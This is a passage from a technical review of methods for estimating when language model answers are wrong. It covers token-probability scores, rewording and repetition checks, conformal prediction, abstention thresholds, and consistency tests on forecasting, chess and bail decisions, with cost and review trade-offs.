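The way a study reads the word probabilities matters as well. Gabriel and Wang looked only at the first word, or part of a word, that belongs to the answer itself. Their score is

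1 − H / ln 100,

where H is the entropy of the model's 100 most likely choices at that point. It is 1 if one choice has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. It takes a single call, compared with eleven for agreement among samples (the original answer and ten others).

Gabriel and Wang also ran the regression, which few studies do. Across six combinations of model and question set, the correlation between their single-call score and agreement among samples averaged 0.67. Adding agreement to the single-call score raised AUROC by 0.021 on average (range 0.009 to 0.045). Adding the single-call score to agreement gains more, about 0.048 going by the averages. So on short factual questions, ten extra samples improved only slightly on a score that came with the answer.

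The result may not carry over to models that reason at length before they answer. The reasoning usually settles the first word of the answer before the model writes it, so that word's probability is likely to be close to 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound. Repeated samples can still disagree, because each one starts the reasoning afresh. Some companies also don't release word probabilities, so their customers have to rely on samples, ratings or related questions.

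### Asking the model whether its own answer is right

"Is this answer correct?" is a related question, because the right reply depends on the right answer to the original question. The probability that the model gives to "True" is the signal P(True) again. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, calls this check *same-model self-verification* and asks when it justifies a second call to the model. He tested five small models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, ARC-Challenge (science) and TruthfulQA (misconceptions).

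Phalod measured how probable each option was as a continuation of the question and took the most probable one as the answer, so the model never wrote an answer itself. He scored the options both by average probability per word, which avoids penalizing long options, and by total probability. Each method gives a confidence score from the same call. Self-verification checked the option with the highest average. The table shows AUROC.

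| Model | Questions | Average per word | Whole option | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | ARC-Challenge | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 |
| Qwen-7B | TruthfulQA | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| Phi-2 | ARC-Challenge | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 |
| Phi-2 | TruthfulQA | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | ARC-Challenge | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | TruthfulQA | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |

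Compared with the average, the second call seems very valuable for Qwen-7B and Phi-2. But the average was barely better than guessing on ARC-Challenge, and the total did much better with no extra computation. On TruthfulQA, the total beat self-verification for all five models. One would expect self-verification to help least there, since a model that has learned a misconception will also judge it correct. Rewording the verification prompt moved a smaller Qwen model's AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.548 to 0.620 but made little difference on ARC-Challenge.

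Even the ARC-Challenge results are less favorable than they look, because the two ways of scoring options sometimes choose different answers. Phalod therefore also averaged the error rate over every level of coverage, from keeping only the most confident answer to keeping them all. On this measure, self-verification was only slightly better than the total for Qwen-7B (0.143 against 0.154) and worse for Phi-2 (0.275 against 0.233). Phi-2's totals ranked answers less well than self-verification did, but the answers they chose were probably right more often. Phalod did not combine the signals, so a model with a good total might still gain from the second call.

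### Instability as a measure of difficulty

Bao and colleagues compared rewording with other signals more directly, but they tested how well each signal from one model tracked a problem's difficulty. They used 500 problems from each of two collections of competition mathematics, HARP and E2H-AMC, and measured difficulty as the share of seven other models that got the problem wrong. The table shows rank correlations, which are 1 if the signal and the difficulty put the problems in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

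| Signal | HARP, all problems | E2H-AMC, all problems | HARP, solved problems | E2H-AMC, solved problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among seven rewordings | 0.532 | 0.557 | 0.423 | 0.550 |
| Semantic entropy of seven repeats | 0.509 | 0.508 | 0.398 | 0.476 |
| Length of the solution | 0.573 | 0.489 | 0.481 | 0.588 |
| Average entropy of the word probabilities | 0.236 | 0.262 | 0.150 | 0.133 |

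The last two columns cover only problems that the model itself answered correctly. Every signal still tracked difficulty on these problems, the first three almost as well as before. Bao and colleagues reasonably conclude that instability carries information beyond whether the model's own answer is right.

Models get more hard problems wrong, so instability that signals difficulty is some evidence that an answer is wrong. But if instability rises with difficulty even among correct answers, it will also flag correct answers to hard problems, such as Qwen3-8B's answer to the complex-number problem described earlier. Among problems that the model got wrong, the correlation between disagreement and difficulty was only 0.179. None of these figures measures how often an unstable answer is wrong.

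Another of their cases shows the opposite failure. Qwen3-8B was asked to find (x + 2)² given that √(x + 2) = 2, and it chose option D when the correct option was B. It then answered B to all seven rewordings. The pair-agreement score for the rewordings was perfect, so the problem looked safe by this measure. Comparing the original answer with the rewordings would have exposed the error, because none of them supported it.

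Word probabilities did poorly in this table, but that does not contradict Gabriel and Wang. Bao and colleagues averaged the entropy over the whole response, including the reasoning and formatting, whereas Gabriel and Wang used only the point where the answer starts. Solution length, which is trivial to measure, did about as well as seven rewordings, so a test of added value should include length among the signals the check has to beat.

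### What rewording adds to repetition

If a model answers two wordings of a question differently, the cause may be the wording or just the variation between repeated answers. Repeating the original question measures only that variation, so rewording has to beat an equal number of repeats. The study by Bao and colleagues comes close to a fair comparison, with seven answers for each method. Disagreement among rewordings tracked difficulty better in six of the eight combinations of model and collection, by an average of 0.05 on E2H-AMC and 0.02 on HARP. But rewording also required extra calls to write and verify the new versions, and the two methods used different formulas (pair agreement and entropy), which could account for a gap that small.

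In the averages that Wu and colleagues report, rewording predicts correctness slightly less well than repetition on all six tasks, but their results for single models make that comparison hard to trust. On the arithmetic word problems, rewording's AUROC is exactly 0.020 lower than repetition's for all 16 models, and its calibration error is exactly 0.015 higher for all of them. Separate measurements would not differ by the same amount 16 times, so the rewording figures may not have been measured independently.

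In the same tables, the paper's own method had a higher average AUROC than repetition on all six tasks, by 0.015 to 0.079. The method puts a sentence on the same topic, but with no bearing on the answer, in front of the unchanged question. It used 60 answers per question, 30 with the added sentence and 30 without. For GPT-4.1, however, it did slightly worse than repetition on short factual questions (0.742 against 0.762) and on code (0.844 against 0.857). If the averages are sound, changing the text around a question reveals some fragile answers that repetition misses. That is plausible, since repeats at moderate randomness can return the same answer every time.

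Few studies combine rewording and word probabilities in one score. Kissling and colleagues did, using a probability-weighted share of rewordings, although their choice of which answer to grade may have inflated the score's results. Rabinovich and colleagues included rewording and repeated sampling in the same regression, but the gain they report is for the whole set of predictors. Yang, Chen and Pitas found that rewording had a higher AUROC than output probabilities in every comparison, but the two methods ranked different sets of answers.

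### The missing test for logical relations

Unlike rewordings, negations, sub-questions and other consequences can draw on different knowledge, as "Does 7 divide 91?" does. If the model's errors on these questions are less closely related to its uncertainty about its first answer, the questions should behave more like check B than check A. Several studies are relevant, but none separately measures what such questions add to the model's own confidence.

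BTProp, by Hou and colleagues, comes closest to testing whether the checks add anything to the model's own confidence, because it starts with GPT-3.5's score for a claim and improves on it. But on scientific text, it did worse than that score when it used only one kind of logical relation, either premises or the claim's parts. It did better with sampled corrections, which are much like repeated answers.

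Madhwal and colleagues compared sub-questions with seven repeated samples using nearly equal computation, but they did not combine the two signals. Answering in steps also gives a weaker model a second, often better attempt at the question, so some of the advantage of sub-questions for Llama 3.3 70B may come from comparing against a more accurate answer rather than from the logical relation between the answers. MetaQA also beat repeated sampling, but its score mixes negations with plain restatements.

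Probes of a network's activations are harder for consistency checks to beat. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes a probe trained on correct and incorrect answers to TruthfulQA questions and tested on reworded answers to questions it had not seen. Its AUROC was 0.926 on Qwen2-7B, although TruthfulQA is the dataset on which agreement among rewordings has done worst. The test gave the probe both a right and a wrong answer to each question, so it doesn't show how well the probe would spot the model's own mistakes. Unlike a consistency check, the probe also needs graded answers for training. The paper does not combine the probe with a consistency check.

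To settle the matter, a study would need to check each answer in one batch of graded answers by repeating the question, rewording it, and asking about its logical consequences, with the same number of extra calls for each method. It would then add each result to a regression that already included the word probabilities at the start of the answer and the length of the solution. The errors that matter most are the confident ones. Tan and colleagues found that errors that survive every repeat also look more like correct answers in the word probabilities, so signals that take little compute are weakest on these errors, and a logical check could help most there. Such errors are rare among a good model's confident answers, so the batch would have to be large. In the example at the start of this section, finding 300 of them would take 10,000 graded answers.

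## Flagging answers for review and abstaining

Somebody chooses a *threshold* for the score. The system sends answers that score above it straight to the user, and withholds the rest or sends them to a person for review.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 150 of them are wrong. A consistency check flags 60% of the wrong answers (90) and 10% of the right ones (85). The table compares a reviewer who reads these 175 answers with one who reads 175 chosen at random.

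| Answers reviewed | Errors found | Errors left among the other 825 |
|---|---|---|
| The 175 flagged ones | 90 | 60 (7.3%) |
| 175 at random | 26 | 124 (15%) |

With the check, reviewers find more than three times as many errors for the same amount of work. If nobody can review the flagged answers and the system withholds them instead, users see 825 answers with the same 7.3% error rate but lose 85 correct answers.

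An answer is worth reviewing when its chance of being wrong, multiplied by the cost of an error, exceeds the cost of a review. Flagged answers are wrong 51% of the time and the rest 7.3% of the time. If an error costs less than about two reviews, no answer is worth reviewing, and if it costs more than about 14, every answer is. Flagging helps decide which answers to review only between those values. For example, if an error costs as much as 10 reviews, reviewing only the flagged answers in a set of 1,000 has a total cost of 775 reviews (175 for the reviews and 600 for the 60 remaining errors). Reviewing every answer costs 1,000 and reviewing none costs 1,500. These figures assume that the reviewer catches every error.

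A stricter threshold might flag 80% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones, or 375 answers with 120 errors among them. Precision is still 32%, but the 200 additional reviews find only 30 more errors, as many as the reviewer would expect to find in 200 random answers from the original batch. The additional reviews are worth doing only if catching an error is worth more than about 6.7 reviews, so the threshold should depend on the error rate among the answers it adds, not the average across all flagged answers.

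Reviewers who can check only a fixed number of answers can sort them by score and start with the least trustworthy, without choosing a threshold in advance. This requires a graded score, such as the share of rewordings that get the same answer, because a pass/fail check doesn't rank the flagged answers.

### Filtering answers about images

Khan and Fu (2024), in *Consistency and Uncertainty*, used rewordings of a question to decide when a model that answers questions about pictures should abstain. They treated the model as a black box, as customers of a commercial model must. After the model answers, a small question generator uses the picture and the answer to write new questions that should have the same answer. The score is the share of these questions, up to five, to which the model gives its original answer again.

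Many of the new questions were not true rewordings. For a surfing picture and the answer "waves", the generator wrote "what is crashing in the background?" but also "why is the water white?" Answers with more agreement were still right more often on all three sets of questions. One set resembled the model's training data, and another (OK-VQA) required outside knowledge. The link was weakest on the third (AdVQA), which had questions people wrote to fool such models.

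The table shows results for BLIP, a model with about 200 million parameters. Khan and Fu ranked the answers in each row by the model's own confidence and measured how many the model could release before the share of wrong answers reached a limit.

| Answers considered | OK-VQA, 20% wrong | OK-VQA, 40% wrong | AdVQA, 30% wrong | AdVQA, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25% | 61% | 9% | 51% |
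| At least three rewordings agree | 37% | 84% | 10% | 58% |
| All five agree | 44% | 95% | 4% | 53% |

These percentages are shares of the answers in each row, not of all questions. All five rewordings agreed on only about 40% of the OK-VQA questions. Releasing 44% of those means answering about 18% of all questions, fewer than the 25% the system could answer using confidence alone at the same error rate. Requiring only three agreeing rewordings raises this to about 24%. A system that already has the model's confidence therefore gains little from this filter.

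Rewordings are more useful when the provider hides the confidence scores, but the gain is modest. On OK-VQA, between 40% and 45% of the answers that matched the answers to all five rewordings were wrong, compared with more than 45% of all answers. On AdVQA, more than half of the answers that matched all five were wrong. The models are small by current standards, which Khan and Fu list as a limitation.

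### What a conformal guarantee covers

*Conformal prediction* uses graded examples to set a threshold that comes with a guarantee. Instead of one answer, it returns a set of answers that should contain the correct one. For a multiple-choice test and a target of 90%, the simplest version works like this:

1. Take 99 graded questions and score how implausible the model finds the correct option in each, for example 1 minus its probability.
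2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new question, keep every option whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the new question comes from the same source as the 99, the score of its correct option is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks. So there is a 90% chance that it is among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct option. The guarantee holds however bad the model is, because a bad model produces larger sets.

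The argument requires one assumption, *exchangeability*, meaning that every order of the graded questions and the new one is equally likely. This holds when all the questions are drawn at random from one pool, but not when users start asking harder questions after the calibration.

Rewording questions can also break the assumption. Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, calibrated on original questions and tested on reworded ones. They trained a small classifier on graded questions to predict the correct option from the model's activations, built a score from it, and averaged the score over several wordings. They prove that the guarantee still holds under this mismatch if rewording a reworded question produces the same range of wordings as rewording the original. The table shows averages for Qwen3-8B over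 five sets of questions with six options each, with a target of 90%.

| Score | Options in the set | Sets with the correct option |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities, one wording | 2.89 | 91.4% |
| Model's probabilities, six wordings | 2.04 | 86.1% |
| Classifier, one wording | 1.36 | 90.0% |
| Classifier, six wordings | 1.33 | 89.8% |

Averaging the model's own probabilities over six wordings missed the target by almost four points, which suggests that real rewordings meet the condition only approximately. With the classifier, the sets were much smaller and close to the target, but nearly all of the improvement came from the classifier itself. Averaging over wordings made the sets only slightly smaller, although it also made them change less when a question was reworded.

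The 90% is an average over all questions, so coverage can be 99% on easy ones and 60% on hard ones. It also applies to sets of options, so a system that answers only when the set has one option can be wrong more than 10% of the time. Suppose the method returns a single option for 800 questions and all six options for the other 200. The full sets always contain the correct option, so all 100 misses fall among the 800 single answers. The system would be wrong on 12.5% of the questions it answers, although the 90% guarantee holds.

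*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a rule that bounds the error rate among released answers and works with any uncertainty score. For each candidate threshold, the rule measures the error rate among the graded answers that the threshold would release and computes an upper confidence bound on the true rate. It then picks the threshold that releases the most answers while keeping the bound below the target error rate.

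The bound makes the rule cautious when there are few graded answers. If the true error rate is about 7% and the grader finds 7 errors in 100 released answers, the 95% upper bound is about 13%, so the rule would reject that threshold for a 10% target. With 29 errors in 400 answers, the bound is just below 10%.

### Questions that nobody can grade

None of this is possible without an answer key. Fluri and colleagues studied three tasks that lack one: judging chess positions beyond human skill, forecasting future events and making legal decisions.

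In chess, they tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that scores a position from −1 for a sure loss to 1 for a sure win. Rotating a board without pawns changes nothing about the game (apart from castling, which they excluded), so the score should stay the same. In one case, the engine's estimate of a player's winning chance shifted by 69 percentage points after a rotation. In a position from a master-level game, the engine estimated Black's winning chance at 68% and recommended a move that let White force checkmate, then put the chance at 0% once Black had played it. Large failures were rare in ordinary positions, but a search that evolved positions to provoke contradictions found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

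They tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on forecasting questions that nobody could yet resolve. The table shows how often the models broke a rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewordings get the same probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Sports records and running totals never move backward | 42.0% | 16.0% |
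| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better on every rule except the last. Repeating identical questions produced less than a fifth as many large violations as rewording them did, so randomness explains only a small part of the violations from rewording.

In the legal test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. Fluri's group then made each suspect's criminal record better or worse and asked again. In 78 cases (5%), the model had refused bail but granted it to the same person with a worse record. A judge should review those cases, which can be identified without knowing the right decision. The other 95% were not flagged, but Fluri and colleagues warn that passing simple checks is no reason to trust a model absolutely.

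### Pricing a contradiction

A gap of 0.1 between two probabilities can be trivial or serious, depending on where it falls between 0 and 1. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2025) measures the gap by how much money a trader could make from it. If a forecaster gives both the Democratic and the Republican candidate a 60% chance of winning an election, a trader can sell a bet on each for 60 cents that pays $1 if that candidate wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1.

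At fixed prices the trader could repeat this forever, so the researchers assume a market whose prices move as the trader bets. The score is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee whatever happens. For a claim with probability p and its negation with probability q, it is

V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The score is 0 when p and q add up to 1. It is 0.010 for p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, and 0.057 for p = 0.89 and q = 0.01, although both sums are off by 0.1. The second pair scores worse because one answer gives an event a 1% chance and the other implies an 11% chance. All ten rules are scored in the same unit, so profits from different rules can be added up.

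Once the outcomes were known, they compared the average profit from each forecaster with its Brier score. A forecaster here is a language model prompted in a particular way. The table shows the correlations for some of the rules. A positive number means that more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
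| Rewordings match | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Negations add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten rules | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The result comes from comparing only about a dozen forecasters, so it holds per forecaster and not per question. It can help someone choose between two systems before the events happen. Paleka and colleagues also point out that better models may be both more consistent and more accurate. For comparison, the forecasters' error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38.

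The score would also be hard to use for flagging answers. The researchers counted a pair as a failure if the guaranteed profit was at least 0.01, and OpenAI's o1-mini failed more than half of its negation pairs. Newer models may produce fewer flags. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most of the models it tested did very well on two consistency measures, but those measures compare the probabilities a model gives to different outcomes of one event.

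### Philosophical questions

Philosophical questions have no answer key and, unlike forecasting questions, won't get one later. Caspar Oesterheld ran a small experiment, posted on the forum LessWrong, to test whether consistency could replace an answer key. He used a dataset in which models rate critiques on conceptual topics, and he could compare their ratings with a reference to get an error score. Models helped him write 398 lightly reworded critiques, and he approved each one by hand.

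His measure of inconsistency is the squared difference between a model's average ratings for the two wordings, divided by the variance of its ratings over the whole dataset. Without that division, a model that gives almost everything the same rating would look very consistent.

| What varied | Number compared | Correlation of inconsistency with error |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 32 | 0.38 |
| Prompt and randomness, GPT-5 Nano | 116 | 0.24 |
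| Prompt and randomness, Claude Haiku 3 | 105 | 0.03 |

The first figure leaves out one extremely inconsistent model, and including it halves the correlation to 0.19. Oesterheld considers the GPT-5 Nano result good evidence of a real but weak link. The comparison is again between models or prompts, not single ratings.

### Setting a threshold without labels

Someone without graded answers can still control how many answers a system withholds, since that depends only on the scores. *Knowing When to Quit*, a 2026 study of models that stop partway through their reasoning, found that thresholds set for a given abstention rate missed that rate on new data by an average of less than 1.2 percentage points.

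The error rate is another matter. In each row of this table, the check flags 175 of 1,000 answers:

| Wrong answers overall | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Errors among the flagged | Errors among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 145 | 17% | 2.4% |
| 150 | 90 | 85 | 51% | 7.3% |
| 400 | 100 | 75 | 57% | 36% |

A user who sees only the flags cannot tell these cases apart. Reviewing the flagged answers gives the fourth number in the row but not the fifth, because nobody has checked the answers that passed. A reviewer can estimate the fifth by also checking a random sample of those. Seven errors in a sample of 100 would put the error rate among passing answers at roughly 3% to 14%.

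Exact rules seem to avoid the problem, since any reversal in the bail test is a contradiction, but most scores are continuous. When Fluri and colleagues rotated and mirrored chess boards, 20.2% of the evaluations differed by more than 0.05 and 0.09% by more than 0.5. The lower limit would flag about 200 times as many positions for review as the higher one, and without an answer key no one can tell which limit separates the harmless differences from the serious ones.

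Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, use agreement between a model's answers in place of correctness labels. They draw two answers to each of many ungraded questions, record whether the two match, and fit a rising curve that converts the model's confidence score into the probability of a match. If answers with a score near 0.9 match only 70% of the time, a new answer with that score gets a confidence of 0.7, with no second sample required. One use they describe is a mathematics tutor on a phone that has to decide whether to answer a student or defer to a teacher.

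They guarantee that the confidence comes close to the true rate of agreement, given enough ungraded questions, but not that it comes close to the rate of correctness. Its error as an estimate of correctness is at most its error as an estimate of agreement plus the gap between how often such answers repeat and how often they are right. In tests on 36 combinations of model and task, calibration to correctness improved substantially. But if a model repeats a wrong answer 95% of the time, the method will correctly estimate agreement at 0.95, and the answer will pass a release threshold of 0.9.

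### What the extra calls cost

Checking each answer with ten calls takes 10,000 calls for the 1,000 answers in the first example. This finds about 64 more errors than random review, or one extra error for every 157 calls. That is cheap if a call costs a fraction of a cent and a reviewer costs dollars, but less so for a reasoning model that takes minutes over each answer. In the bail test, using ten altered records per suspect took 15,600 calls to produce 78 flags, or 200 calls per flag.

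Logical rules are more expensive, because a model also has to write and verify the related questions. Paleka and colleagues count 49 model calls per question to apply all ten of their rules. They also considered applying the rules repeatedly, putting each related forecast through the same process before using it. They estimated that this would cost about $0.02 per question for one round and $2,500 for four, using the inexpensive model GPT-4o mini.

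### Correcting a flagged answer

A system can withhold an answer if it has good evidence that the answer is wrong, but to correct the answer it also has to find a better one. In the first example, 85 of the 175 flagged answers are right, so replacing them all automatically lowers accuracy unless the replacements are right more than 49% of the time on these difficult questions. Methods that repair contradictions can improve accuracy, as the earlier results show, but they usually improve consistency much more.

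Paleka and colleagues replaced a model's forecasts with the ones a trader's bets would produce. If the model gives 0.7 for one wording of a question and 0.4 for another, both become 0.555. Four rounds of this with negation cut the average profit a trader could guarantee from GPT-4o mini's inconsistent forecasts on negation pairs from 0.036 to 0.004. But the profit rose from 0.084 to 0.136 on a rule linking several conditional probabilities, which the correction had not used. Accuracy did not reliably improve. Fluri and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they told GPT-4 to consider the opposite question before answering. Large negation failures fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, while failures on rewordings rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

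A more successful method also gives the corrector the reasoning behind the forecasts. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had GPT-5.1 search for news and forecast a question along with related ones, such as its negation and looser versions of the same event. They then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to read all the forecasts and reasoning and produce revised probabilities. The table shows the change in Brier score on 1,587 test questions, where a negative number is an improvement.

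| Correction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% |
| Average of ten forecasts of the same question | −6.6% |
| Nearest consistent set of probabilities | −2.8% |
| Trained model without the reasoning | −2.7% |
| Untrained model | +4.0% |

The untrained model removed every contradiction but made the forecasts worse. Averaging ten forecasts was more than twice as effective as moving to the nearest consistent set, although it left many contradictions. Most of the trained model's advantage came from the reasoning, which can show that one forecast relies on a news report that another missed. Yuan and colleagues could correct new forecasts without knowing their outcomes, but training the model required the outcomes of about a year of earlier questions.
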